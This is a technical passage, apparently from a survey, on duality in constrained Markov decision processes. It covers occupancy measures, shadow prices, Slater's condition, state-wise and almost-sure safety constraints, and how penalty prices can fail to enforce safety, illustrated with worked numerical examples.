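Under mild conditions, an ordinary discounted CMDP has zero duality gap. It has no equivalent of the solvency limits that restricted trade before the final date in the markets without a shadow price. We can see why the gap is zero if we describe a policy by the time it spends in each situation, because reward and cost are linear in that time, although they are nonlinear in the action probabilities.

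### The Work and Repair example

A machine has two states, Work and Repair, and starts in Work. The discount factor is 0.9. In Work, the agent can push, which gives a reward of 2 and leads to Repair half the time, or ease, which gives a reward of 1 and keeps the machine in Work. A step in Repair gives no reward, incurs a cost of 1 and returns the machine to Work.

An agent that always eases earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and incurs no cost. If the agent always pushes, its reward V and cost K, counted from a visit to Work, satisfy

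V = 2 + 0.9(½V + ½ × 0.9V) and K = 0.9(½K + ½(1 + 0.9K)),

because a visit to Repair delays everything else by one step. The solutions are V = 13.79 and K = 3.10.

If the agent pushes with probability q at each visit to Work, its expected cost is 0.45q/(0.1 + 0.045q), which is 1.84 at q = 0.5. The average of the costs at q = 0 and q = 1 is 1.55, so averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their costs. Ding and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs the reward is not concave in the policy's parameters and the set of parameters that satisfy the constraint is not convex. The standard duality theorems for convex problems therefore do not apply directly.

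### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends on each state-action pair:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ].

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected reward at step t is the sum of r(s, a) over all pairs, weighted by their probabilities at that step. Adding up the steps and collecting the terms for each pair gives

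R(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) × Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a),

where the sum is over all state-action pairs. The same formula with c in place of r gives C(π). Both are linear in ρ.

The shares have to be consistent with the way the environment moves. Time spent in a state comes either from runs that start there or from transitions into it, so for every state s

Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

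where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these flow equations are the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. To find its action probabilities, divide each pair's share by the total share of its state:

π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s, a′).

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses this formula to prove that policies with memory have no advantage over stationary ones in a discounted CMDP with finitely many states and actions. Any policy, even one that uses the whole history of the run, has an occupancy measure, and the ratio above gives a stationary policy from that measure. The state shares of the two policies solve the same linear equations, which have only one solution because γ is below 1. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy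 measure, and so the same reward and cost.

The best stationary policy can depend on where runs start, which does not happen in an ordinary Markov decision process. In the blog post's example, which has a left and a right state, the best policy always moves right if half the runs start on the left, but never moves right if all of them start there.

The constrained problem is now a linear program, which means maximising a linear function under linear constraints:

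maximise (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)
subject to (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ b, the flow equations, and ρ(s, a) ≥ 0.

In the example, let x, y and z be the shares of time spent pushing, easing and in Repair. The shares add up to 1, and the flow equation for Repair is z = 0.45x. Substituting these into the formulas for reward and cost gives

R = 10(2x + y) = 10 + 5.5x and C = 10z = 4.5x.

A budget of 1 allows x = 0.222, so the constrained optimum is 11.22. Every policy in this example satisfies R = 10 + (5.5/4.5)C, so the best reward rises linearly with the budget, with slope 11/9 (about 1.22), until the budget reaches 3.10, and stays constant after that.

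The slope is the shadow price, and we can check it by adding a single push to a policy that otherwise always eases. The push earns 1 more than easing. With probability one half, it sends the machine to Repair at the next step, which costs 1 and delays later rewards worth 10 by one step. After discounting, the expected extra cost is 0.45 and the expected loss from the delay is 0.9 × ½ × (10 − 9) = 0.45. The push thus adds 0.55 in reward and 0.45 in cost, a ratio of 11/9. At this price, the best value in the priced problem is 10. Adding the price times the budget gives a dual value of 10 + 11/9 ≈ 11.22, which equals the constrained optimum.

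If some policy in a CMDP with finitely many states and actions meets the budget, linear programming duality guarantees that the duality gap is zero and that a finite shadow price attains the dual value.

### One draw per run or one draw per visit

The agent can use a budget of exactly 1 in two natural ways. The first is a lottery over policies, in which one random draw at the start decides whether the agent pushes or eases for the whole run. The expected cost is 3.10 times the probability of pushing, so that probability must be 1/3.10 = 0.322. The second is a stationary policy that pushes with probability 0.222/0.9 = 0.247 at each visit to Work. We get this probability from the linear program by dividing the share of pushing by the share of time in Work.

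| Policy | Share pushing | Share easing | Share in Repair | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ease | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Always push | 0.690 | 0 | 0.310 | 13.79 | 3.10 |
| Lottery: push for the whole run with probability 0.322 | 0.222 | 0.678 | 0.100 | 11.22 | 1 |
| Push with probability 0.247 at each visit | 0.222 | 0.678 | 0.100 | 11.22 | 1 |
| Push with probability 0.322 at each visit | 0.281 | 0.592 | 0.127 | 11.55 | 1.27 |

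The two probabilities differ because runs that always push spend 31 per cent of their discounted time in Repair, where the agent has no decision to make. These runs make up 32.2 per cent of all runs but only 24.7 per cent of the discounted time in Work. An agent that pushed with the lottery's probability at each visit to Work would exceed the budget by 27 per cent.

The lottery and the stationary policy have the same expected cost but distribute it differently. Under the lottery, about two thirds of runs incur no cost, while the others have an expected cost of 3.10. Under the stationary policy, every run starts with an expected cost of 1.

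A stationary policy that randomises can also be turned into a lottery over simpler policies, such as ones that never randomise. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when the policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of such simpler policies. In the example, the simpler policies are "always push" and "always ease".

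The linear program also limits how much randomising is necessary. *Linear programming formulation*, a set of lecture notes, explains that a corner of the feasible set has at most as many positive entries as the program has constraints. Without a budget there is one flow equation per state, so a corner uses one action in each state the agent visits. A budget adds one constraint, which allows at most one extra action, so some optimal policy randomises in at most one state and between only two actions. Allowing only deterministic policies can create a duality gap.

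### The 2019 proof

Paternain and colleagues proved that the duality gap is zero when rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Their theorem also covers continuous states and actions, as in robot control, where the linear program has infinitely many unknowns. The main step of the proof is to show that P(b), the best reward achievable with budget b, is concave, so each further unit of budget adds no more reward than the one before.

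1. Take two budgets b₁ and b₂, with optimal policies π₁ and π₂ and occupancy measures ρ₁ and ρ₂. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1.
2. The set of occupancy measures is convex, by a 1988 theorem of Vivek Borkar. Some policy π therefore has the occupancy measure wρ₁ + (1 − w)ρ₂.
3. Cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so π costs at most wb₁ + (1 − w)b₂. Reward is linear too, so π earns exactly wP(b₁) + (1 − w)P(b₂).
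4. The best policy for the budget wb₁ + (1 − w)b₂ earns at least as much as π. Hence P(wb₁ + (1 − w)b₂) ≥ wP(b₁) + (1 − w)P(b₂), which is the definition of concavity.

To see why the second step holds, suppose we draw a policy once at the start, π₁ with probability w and π₂ otherwise, and follow it throughout. This gives exactly the mixed occupancy measure, and a stationary policy can reproduce that measure.

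To get from a concave curve to a zero gap, Paternain and colleagues cite a standard theorem, which has a simple geometric explanation. At any point inside its range, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Slater's condition ensures that b is inside the range, because the agent could still meet a slightly smaller budget. The line therefore has a finite slope λ, which is not negative because a larger budget never hurts. A policy π with cost C(π) cannot earn more than the best reward for a budget of that size, so

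R(π) ≤ P(C(π)) ≤ P(b) + λ(C(π) − b).

Rearranging gives R(π) − λC(π) + λb ≤ P(b) for every policy, so d(λ) ≤ P(b). Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so the gap is zero and λ attains the dual value. With several constraints, a plane with one slope per budget replaces the line.

Without Slater's condition, b may lie at the left end of the curve, where the slope can be infinite and perhaps no finite price is enough. The proof also relies on a single known set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that the gap may be positive when the designer is uncertain about the model and plans for the worst case. A policy then has a different occupancy measure under each possible model, so its worst-case reward and cost are no longer linear in any single occupancy measure.

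### How large the price can be

If a policy π̄ stays below the budget by a margin ξ, the optimal price is at most (P(b) − R(π̄))/ξ, a bound from Ding and colleagues. In the machine example, always easing leaves the whole budget of 1 unused, so the bound is (11.22 − 10)/1 = 11/9, which equals the optimal price.

A designer rarely knows P(b) in advance but can use any upper bound on it, including the value of d at a trial price. At a price of zero, the agent always pushes and d(0) = 13.79, so the optimal price lies between 0 and 13.79 − 10 = 3.79. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the price is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). Ding and colleagues keep the price between 0 and twice this bound during training. If there are several constraints, the same argument bounds the sum of their prices, with ξ as the smallest slack.

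A designer can also use a bound on the price to choose how heavily to penalise overruns. Suppose a policy's expected cost exceeds the budget by v, and a penalty of Mv is subtracted from its expected reward. Staying below the budget earns no penalty or reward. Exceeding the budget by v can raise the expected reward at most λv above the constrained optimum, so after the penalty the policy is at least (M − λ)v worse than that optimum. If M is at least 2λ and the policy's penalised reward is within δ of the constrained optimum, its overrun is at most 2δ/M. In the example, with M = 4 and δ = 0.1, the overrun is at most 0.05. This penalty depends on the policy's total expected cost, so it differs from subtracting a fixed price from the reward at each step.

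### Policies represented by neural networks

The proof allows any rule for choosing actions, but in practice the policy is usually a neural network with finitely many parameters. The occupancy measures these networks can produce might not form a convex set. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is small if the networks can closely approximate every policy.

The paper calls a family of networks ε-universal if, for every policy π, the family contains a policy π_θ whose action probabilities differ from those of π by at most ε in total in every state. Small differences can accumulate, because a different action now leads to different states later, but the paper proves that the occupancy measures of π and π_θ differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total.

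Let B_r and B_c be the largest sizes of the reward and cost per step, and let D_θ be the dual value when only the networks' policies are available. D_θ cannot exceed P(b), because removing policies lowers d(λ) or leaves it unchanged at every price. In the other direction,

D_θ ≥ P(b) − (B_r + λ_ε B_c) × ε/(1 − γ)²,

where λ_ε is the optimal price for a slightly smaller budget, tightened by B_c ε/(1 − γ)². The published theorem has 1 − γ in place of its square, in both the bound and the tightening. Its proof omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) that converts shares of time into total reward.

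A small example shows that the square is necessary. An agent earns 1 per step until it leaves its starting state, and nothing afterward. The discount factor is 0.9, and the budget has no effect, so the price is zero. The best policy never leaves and earns 10. Suppose the available policies all leave with probability at least 0.005 per step, which makes the family 0.01-universal. The best of them earns 9.57, so the loss is 0.43, which exceeds the published formula's bound of 0.1 but is within the corrected bound of 1.

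The same reasoning bounds the best reward the networks can achieve within the budget. A network that approximates the optimal policy for the tightened budget keeps its cost within b, and its reward is no lower than the bound above. The gap between the networks' dual value and their constrained optimum is therefore no larger than the error term. In the machine example, the error term is about 322ε, so guaranteeing a loss below 1 per cent of the optimal reward requires an ε of about 0.00035.

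The approximation assumption is demanding. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use are not universal in this sense, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. For example, a network that outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve cannot represent a policy that randomizes between two distant actions and never takes one in between. Even when a network can represent the right policy, the theorem does not guarantee that training will find it.

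Their experiment illustrates both limits. An agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter route uses an unsafe bridge, which the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. When the researchers solved the priced problem exactly at each step, the gap fell almost to zero. When they took only one gradient step before changing the price, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. They also grouped grid cells so that the policy had to treat every cell in a group alike. Coarser groups led to larger gaps, and with the coarsest the agent could not learn a successful policy.

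*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) proves a version of the theorem for constraints on the discounted time spent in safe states. This version requires Slater's condition to hold for the problem restricted to networks, meaning that some network must satisfy the constraint with a margin. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) applies the original theorem to a risk-averse objective, again with a single factor of 1 − γ in the error term.

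### Long-run average reward

Some systems, such as communication networks, run indefinitely, and their designers care about the average reward and cost per step. Without discounting, the occupancy measure is the long-run share of time spent on each state-action pair, and the flow equations no longer contain the starting distribution. The starting state can still matter if the agent can get stuck in one part of the environment.

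The simplest case is a unichain problem, in which the system eventually settles into a single group of states and stays there under every deterministic stationary policy. The stationary policies then produce every solution of the flow equations, so linear programming duality again gives a zero gap. The machine is an example. Always pushing leaves it in Repair one third of the time, with an average reward of 4/3 and an average cost of 1/3. Always easing has an average reward of 1 and no cost. The price is therefore (4/3 − 1)/(1/3) = 1, compared with 11/9 at a discount factor of 0.9, so a designer who changes the discount factor must also recalculate the price.

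Weakly communicating problems are more general. The agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that the system eventually leaves for good under every policy, but it can also choose to stay in one part of the state space forever. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves that the gap is zero for these problems too, and that a finite shadow price attains the dual value. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and at least one stationary policy that meets the constraint. The paper needs Slater's condition only to bound the shadow price.

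The difficulty is that the occupancy measures of stationary policies may no longer form a convex set. In an example from their paper, restated with a cost, an agent starts in the first of two rooms. Staying there has zero reward and zero cost. Staying in the second room has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, and moving between the rooms has zero reward and a cost of 1. The average cost must not exceed 0.5.

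The agent does best by dividing its time evenly between staying in each room and rarely moving between them. A stationary policy that leaves the first room with probability 0.01 and the second with probability 0.0102 meets the budget and earns 0.490 per step. Smaller probabilities bring the reward closer to 0.5, but with probabilities of zero the agent never leaves the first room and earns nothing. The best reward is therefore a limit that no stationary policy reaches. The dual value is also 0.5, at a price of 1.

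Yu and colleagues compare the occupancy measures of stationary policies with the polytope, the flat-sided set of all solutions to the flow equations. Only some boundary points are missing, while all the interior points and all the corners are present. An earlier paper, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes*, had noted this without a rigorous proof. The zero gap follows in three steps:

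1. The constrained problem has the same optimal value over the stationary policies as over the whole polytope. If some interior point satisfies the constraint with room to spare, points on the line from it to the optimum are also interior and come arbitrarily close to the optimum. If there is no such point, the constraint touches the polytope only along a face, and one of that face's corners is optimal.
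2. Linear programming duality gives a zero gap over the polytope and a finite optimal price.
3. At any price, the priced problem maximises a linear function, which reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner. Since stationary policies produce all the corners, the dual function is the same for both sets.

Yu and colleagues also use the result to design an algorithm for learning in an unknown environment with a linear structure. Over T steps, its total shortfall in reward and its total constraint violation grow roughly as T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier method. This guarantee assumes that an optimal stationary policy exists, and none exists in the two-room example.

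In multichain problems, the most general kind, some choices may be irreversible. Yu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the gap is zero over stationary policies, because their argument about interior points and corners may fail. An example shows that the gap can be positive. At each step, an agent can stay, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or leave permanently, with no further reward or cost. The budget is again 0.5. A stationary policy with any chance of leaving eventually leaves, so its average reward and cost are both zero. A policy that never leaves has an average cost of 1, which exceeds the budget. The constrained optimum over stationary policies is therefore 0, while the dual value is 0.5, at a price of 1. It remains unsettled which multichain problems have a zero gap over stationary policies.

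The gap in this example disappears if the agent can change its policy over time. It can leave with probability one half at the first step and otherwise stay forever, which gives an average reward and cost of 0.5 each. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* gives an algorithm for computing optimal policies in multichain problems. In general, these policies are randomised and change over time. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* shows that an agent can achieve any feasible long-run state-action frequencies by following one stationary policy and switching once, at a random time, to another.

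## Problems where no finite price is enough

Slater's condition requires a policy that stays below the budget, so it fails when the budget equals the lowest cost any policy can achieve. Safety rules often have this form. For example, a designer who wants no collisions sets a budget of 0, and no policy can have fewer than 0 collisions. Whether a finite price still exists depends on how fast the best reward rises as the budget increases from this minimum.

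### Reward just above the lowest budget

Let b be the lowest achievable cost. The curve P of best reward against budget then starts at b, and by the argument of Paternain and colleagues it is concave. The dual value at b depends only on the part of the curve just to the right:

D = the limit of P(b′) as b′ falls towards b.

The proof compares b with a slightly larger budget b′.

1. At b′ some policy has slack, so a finite price λ′ gives a bound equal to P(b′). At the same price, the bound for the budget b is lower by λ′(b′ − b). Hence D ≤ P(b′) for every b′ above b.
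2. At any price λ, weak duality at b′ gives d(λ) ≥ P(b′) − λ(b′ − b), where d is the dual function for the budget b. The last term vanishes as b′ approaches b, so d(λ) is at least the limit.

The duality gap therefore equals the size of any jump in reward immediately above b. If there is no jump, the gap is zero, and a finite price attains the dual value if and only if the curve starts with a finite slope.

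In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, the slope is always finite. The priced problem has an optimum among the deterministic stationary policies, and there are only finitely many of these. A price is high enough if none of them gains more reward than it pays for in extra cost, so the lowest sufficient price is the largest value of

(R(π) − P(b)) / (C(π) − b)

over the deterministic policies that cost more than b, or zero if no such value is positive. In the Work and Repair example with a budget of 0, the only such policy is to push every time, and the ratio is 3.79/3.10, or 11/9. Every higher price also attains the dual value of 10. Without Slater's condition, there is no upper limit on how high an optimal price can be.

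With infinitely many states or actions, the list of ratios is infinite and may have no largest value.

### An infinite slope and a jump

Suppose an agent acts once and chooses a number x between 0 and 1, for a reward of √x and a cost of x. With a budget of 0 it must choose x = 0, so the constrained optimum is 0. In the priced problem, the agent raises x until the extra reward from a further increase, 1/(2√x), falls to the price. For a price of at least 1/2 this gives x = 1/(4λ²), and the bound is

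d(λ) = √x − λx = 1/(2λ) − 1/(4λ) = 1/(4λ).

| Price λ | Best x, which is also the cost | Reward | Upper bound d(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

The bound tends to 0 as the price grows, so the duality gap is zero, but no finite price brings the bound to 0. The best reward for a budget b is √b, which has an infinite slope at 0. A designer who can accept a budget of 0.0001 has a finite price of 50.

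Now suppose the agent can choose any action n = 1, 2, 3, …, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1/n, or a null action with no reward and no cost. A budget of 0 permits only the null action, so the constrained optimum is again 0. In the priced problem, action n is worth 1 − λ/n, which is close to 1 when n is large. Every finite price λ therefore gives a bound of 1, and the duality gap is 1. Any positive budget raises the constrained optimum to 1. For example, a budget of one millionth permits action 1,000,000.

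Both examples have bounded rewards and costs, so they violate only one assumption of Paternain and colleagues' theorem, Slater's condition. *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) also uses this condition to prove that the gap is zero and that optimal prices exist.

The jump arises because, as n grows, the actions approach one that has a reward of 1 and no cost but is unavailable to the agent. If the agent could take it, the constrained optimum would be 1 and the gap would close. In a one-step problem, such a jump cannot occur if the set of actions is closed and bounded and the reward and cost vary continuously with the action, as they do in the square-root example.

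A finite price can also fail when there are infinitely many states, even with only two actions in each. Suppose the agent starts in state k = 1, 2, 3, … with probability 2⁻ᵏ. It can act, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 2⁻ᵏ, or do nothing. With a budget of 0, it must do nothing in every state, but at any finite price it still acts in some states. At a price of 8, for example, acting is worthwhile in state 4 and all later states, and the bound is 1/12. A price that varies with the state could stop the agent everywhere if it were above 2ᵏ in each state k, but no single finite price is high enough for every state.

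### A price for every state

A rule that must hold in every state is a separate constraint for each state, so its price is a function of the state, λ(s). *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) trains a neural network to represent this function. At the optimum, the price is positive only in states where the safety constraint limits the reward. If every policy starting from some state exceeds the safety limit, the price there has no finite optimum, because raising it always lowers the dual bound. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) relies on this, because as the price in an unsafe starting state tends to infinity, the reward stops mattering there and the agent only tries to reduce the danger.

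A computer needs a finite number, so *Feasible Actor-Critic* treats any price above a chosen threshold as infinite. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a method for planning the motion of self-driving cars, does the same. But a high price does not prove that a state is unsafe. In the example with states k = 1, 2, 3, …, a threshold of 1,000 would mark state 10 and all later states as unsafe, even though doing nothing is safe in those states.

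Price networks are also hard to train. The usual method changes the network's parameters in proportion to the violations, but a change meant for one state also alters the price in neighbouring states, and the policy swings between recklessness and excessive caution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate a target price for each state,

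target(s) = max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0},

and fit the network to these targets. F(s) is the discounted number of unsafe steps that follow from s, and ρ is a penalty weight. They also add a penalty on the square of the violation, which acts before the price has had time to adjust.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the prices converge to an optimal price function and that any limit of the policies solves the constrained problem. The proof assumes that F is convex in the policy, but the expected cost in the Work and Repair example is not. It also assumes that an optimal price function exists and that its square has a finite average. The example with states k = 1, 2, 3, … has no such function, because even the average of the required prices is infinite.

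Their method's exact constraint is F(s) ≤ 0. Since F is never negative, no policy has slack in any state, and the formula for the target can raise a price but never lower it. To avoid overcautious policies, they relaxed the limit to 0.1 in their experiments, which makes slack possible. On eight simulated robot tasks, with five training runs each, their method had the best overall balance of reward and cost among the algorithms compared. These results are for the relaxed limit, so they do not show that the method can enforce a complete ban on unsafe states.

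If the limit applies to the highest cost in a run, state-dependent prices may fail for another reason. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that the duality gap can be positive even under Slater's condition.

### Failures that come after a delay

A single finite penalty can enforce a complete ban on failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic systems in which the agent receives a fixed penalty if it ever fails. Some states are not failures but make failure inevitable, such as when a car is too close to a wall to brake in time. The paper proves that if failure always follows within T steps of reaching such a state, then above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can and earns the highest reward possible without failing.

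Such a limit T always exists if there are finitely many states and actions. An agent that survived for more steps than there are states would visit some state twice, and could then repeat the same loop forever without failing.

The required penalty grows exponentially with the delay, because the agent discounts the penalty when it takes the fatal step. If that step gains 1 unit of reward and failure follows T steps later, the penalty must exceed 1/γᵀ. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is 2.9 for a delay of 10 steps and 194 for a delay of 50. If the delay has no upper limit, no finite penalty is enough, as in the jump example. Suppose action n earns 1 immediately and causes a failure n steps later. Whatever the penalty p, the agent can bring its return, 1 − pγⁿ, as close to 1 as it likes by choosing a large enough n.

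The penalty needed also depends on the rewards. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When only the target state had a reward, any positive penalty for failure was enough. When they rewarded every position near the target, whatever the satellite's speed, the penalty had to be 111, because failure was already inevitable from some of the rewarded states. When they instead penalised high speeds and use of the thruster, the penalty for failure had to be 136.

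Their theorem does not cover random transitions, but linear programming duality does if the CMDP is finite and some policy avoids all cost. A non-negative cost averages zero only if it is zero with probability one, so an expected budget of 0 is equivalent to a complete ban, and it has a finite price under these conditions.

### Budgets that apply to every run

A designer may also allow some damage, but never more than Δ units in any run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can go left, for 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. The best policy goes left Δ times and then right. A stationary policy cannot do this, because the state is the same at each step. The only stationary policy that stays within the limit goes right immediately and earns no reward.

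A price on damage does not help, because the agent keeps going left forever if the price is below 1, never goes left if it is above 1, and is indifferent if it is exactly 1. If a budget instead limits expected damage to 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, and about a third of runs exceed 5 units of damage.

Adding the remaining budget to the state solves the problem. Castellano and colleagues prove that policies depending only on the original state and the remaining budget are sufficient. In the example, a penalty of more than 1 for each unit of damage beyond Δ then produces the right behaviour. Their method uses a hard barrier, a term that equals zero if the policy is certain to stay within the budget and minus infinity otherwise. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), an earlier paper by the same authors, shows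 that such a barrier can be learned separately from the reward.

They also calculate the smallest budget k(s, a) that makes an action safe:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. Starting from zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives the right values. Only the set of possible transitions matters, so the agent does not need to estimate their probabilities accurately. It does need to see each of them at least once. With 100 states, 4 actions and no possible outcome rarer than 1 per cent, their bound implies that about 1,430 samples of each state-action pair are enough for 95 per cent confidence. Rarer outcomes require proportionally more samples.

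Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the same idea to continuous states and actions. In theory, the agent receives an infinite penalty once it has spent its budget, and they prove that an optimal policy with a finite total cost stays within the budget with probability one. In practice, they use a finite penalty, and they prove that the optimal value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows, assuming among other things that the action set is closed and bounded.

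Even when the value converges, the policy can be unsafe at every finite penalty. If x in the square-root example is the probability of an accident and p is the total penalty for one, the agent accepts an accident probability of 1/(4p²). As p grows, the value tends to that of the safe policy, but the probability never reaches zero. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that even a large penalty may not give a good approximation in some settings.

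Very large penalties also cause numerical problems. In a task with a double pendulum, raising the per-step penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased that number again. On a simpler pendulum task, every test run of the augmented algorithms stayed within the budget, while some runs of the standard constrained methods did not. The researchers tested each trained policy on 100 runs, so a policy with no violations could still have a true violation rate of up to about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

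Tracking the budget enlarges the learning problem by one state variable per constraint, but it lets one policy serve many budgets, since the budget is the variable's starting value. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reviews related methods, including Simmer, which changes the budget on a schedule during training. The paper also cites results by McMahan and Zhu (2024) showing that problems with a cost limit at every step can be computationally hard.

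### How far the comparison with markets goes

Under the mild conditions already given, finite problems have shadow prices in both settings, because linear constraints guarantee Lagrange multipliers even without Slater's condition. In infinite problems, the values obtained with finite prices may approach the constrained value without reaching it, as in the square-root example and the markets without a shadow price.

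However, the prices fail for different reasons. In the square-root example, the price has to grow without limit, which a market price cannot do because it must stay between the bid and the ask. In the solvency example of Czichowsky and colleagues, the dual solution gives a finite candidate price, but it fails because it loosens the investor's solvency limit. A price in a CMDP does not have this effect because it changes the value of each policy, not which policies are available.

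Slack also doesn't guarantee a shadow price in a market, even when it exists at every date, as it does for an investor who keeps everything in cash. By contrast, in a discounted CMDP with a single budget and bounded rewards and costs, one policy with slack guarantees a finite price, however many states and actions there are. The market has a solvency constraint for each date and each outcome, so its closest counterpart is a decision problem with a separate constraint for every state.

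## Why a correct price can fail to select the safe policy

As the one-step example showed, an agent trained at exactly the right price can still break the budget, even when the duality gap is zero. To see why, suppose that the price λ attains the dual value, so that d(λ) = P(b). Every policy π that is optimal in the priced problem then satisfies

R(π) = P(b) + λ(C(π) − b).

If λ is positive, an optimal policy for the priced problem solves the constrained problem only if its cost is exactly b. An optimal policy with a higher cost breaks the budget and earns λ more reward than the constrained solution for each unit above b, while one with a lower cost is safe but earns λ less for each unit below b. All these policies tie in the priced problem because the charge of λ per unit of cost cancels the differences in reward.

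### Deterministic optima and the need to randomise

Csaba Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that many problems must have such ties. His argument, for finitely many states and actions, has three steps:

1. At a fixed price, the priced problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a deterministic optimum.
2. In some CMDPs, every deterministic policy either breaks the budget or earns less than the constrained optimum.
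3. In those CMDPs, the priced problem therefore has an optimum that does not solve the constrained problem, whatever the price.

He calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to think that one can find the right price and then simply solve the priced problem.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that, at a shadow price, every optimal policy for the constrained problem is also optimal for the priced problem. If only randomised policies solve the constrained problem, the priced problem has both a randomised optimum and a deterministic one. It then has infinitely many optima, because any mixture of the two policies' occupancy measures has the same priced value.

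In a finite discounted CMDP of this kind, some of the tied policies are unsafe and others are too cautious. The occupancy measure of the randomised optimum is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Each of these policies must also be optimal in the priced problem, since an average can equal the maximum only if every part does. Their costs, weighted the same way, average b. None has a cost of exactly b, because it would then solve the constrained problem, which no deterministic policy does here. So at least one has a cost above b and at least one has a cost below b.

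In Szepesvári's example with a left and a right state, a run receives a reward of 1 if it starts on the right or moves there at the first step, and later steps do not count. Runs that move right must be no more common than runs that start there. If two thirds of runs start on the left, the best policy moves right with probability one half and has an average reward of 2/3. Always moving breaks the constraint, and never moving gives an average of only 1/3. At the shadow price of 1, the price of moving cancels its reward, so every probability of moving is optimal for the priced objective. The best policy must randomise whenever more than half, but not all, of the runs start on the left.

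He compares the price to an opponent in rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins nothing on average, whatever she plays. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper, so only random play protects her. The same reasoning identifies the right policy in the one-step example, where a risky action has reward 10 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 4 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. Always taking the risky action is worth 10 − 0.7λ once we add back the price of the budget, so an opponent who set the price could lower this value by raising λ. Always playing safe is worth 4 + 0.3λ, which the opponent could lower by reducing λ. Taking the risky action with probability 0.3 is the only policy that is worth the same amount, 5.8, at every price.

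### A problem where the correct prices say nothing

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a small example, the monitoring problem, in which the tie includes every policy. An agent moves between three regions. From region 0 it must go to region 1 or region 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to region 0. It should spend as much time as possible in region 0 while spending at least a third of its time in each of the other two regions.

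One solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability in every region. The agent then spends a third of its time in each region, and no policy can do better because the two requirements leave only a third for region 0. A deterministic stationary policy cannot meet both requirements because it always leaves region 0 for the same neighbour. An agent with memory could meet them without randomness by repeating the cycle 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 2.

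To price the requirements, let each step outside region 1 cost λ₁ and each step outside region 2 cost λ₂. Apart from a constant, this is the same as paying the agent 1 per step in region 0, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2. Up to swapping regions 1 and 2, the possibilities are:

| Prices | Optimal behaviour in the priced problem | Long-run share of time in region 0 |
|---|---|---|
| λ₂ < λ₁ < 1 | Alternate between regions 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
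| λ₁ = λ₂ < 1 | Return to region 0 after every step elsewhere | 1/2 |
| λ₂ < λ₁ = 1 | Anything that avoids region 2 | 0 to 1/2 |
| λ₁ > 1 and λ₁ > λ₂ | Stay in region 1 | 0 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ > 1 | Stay out of region 0 | 0 |
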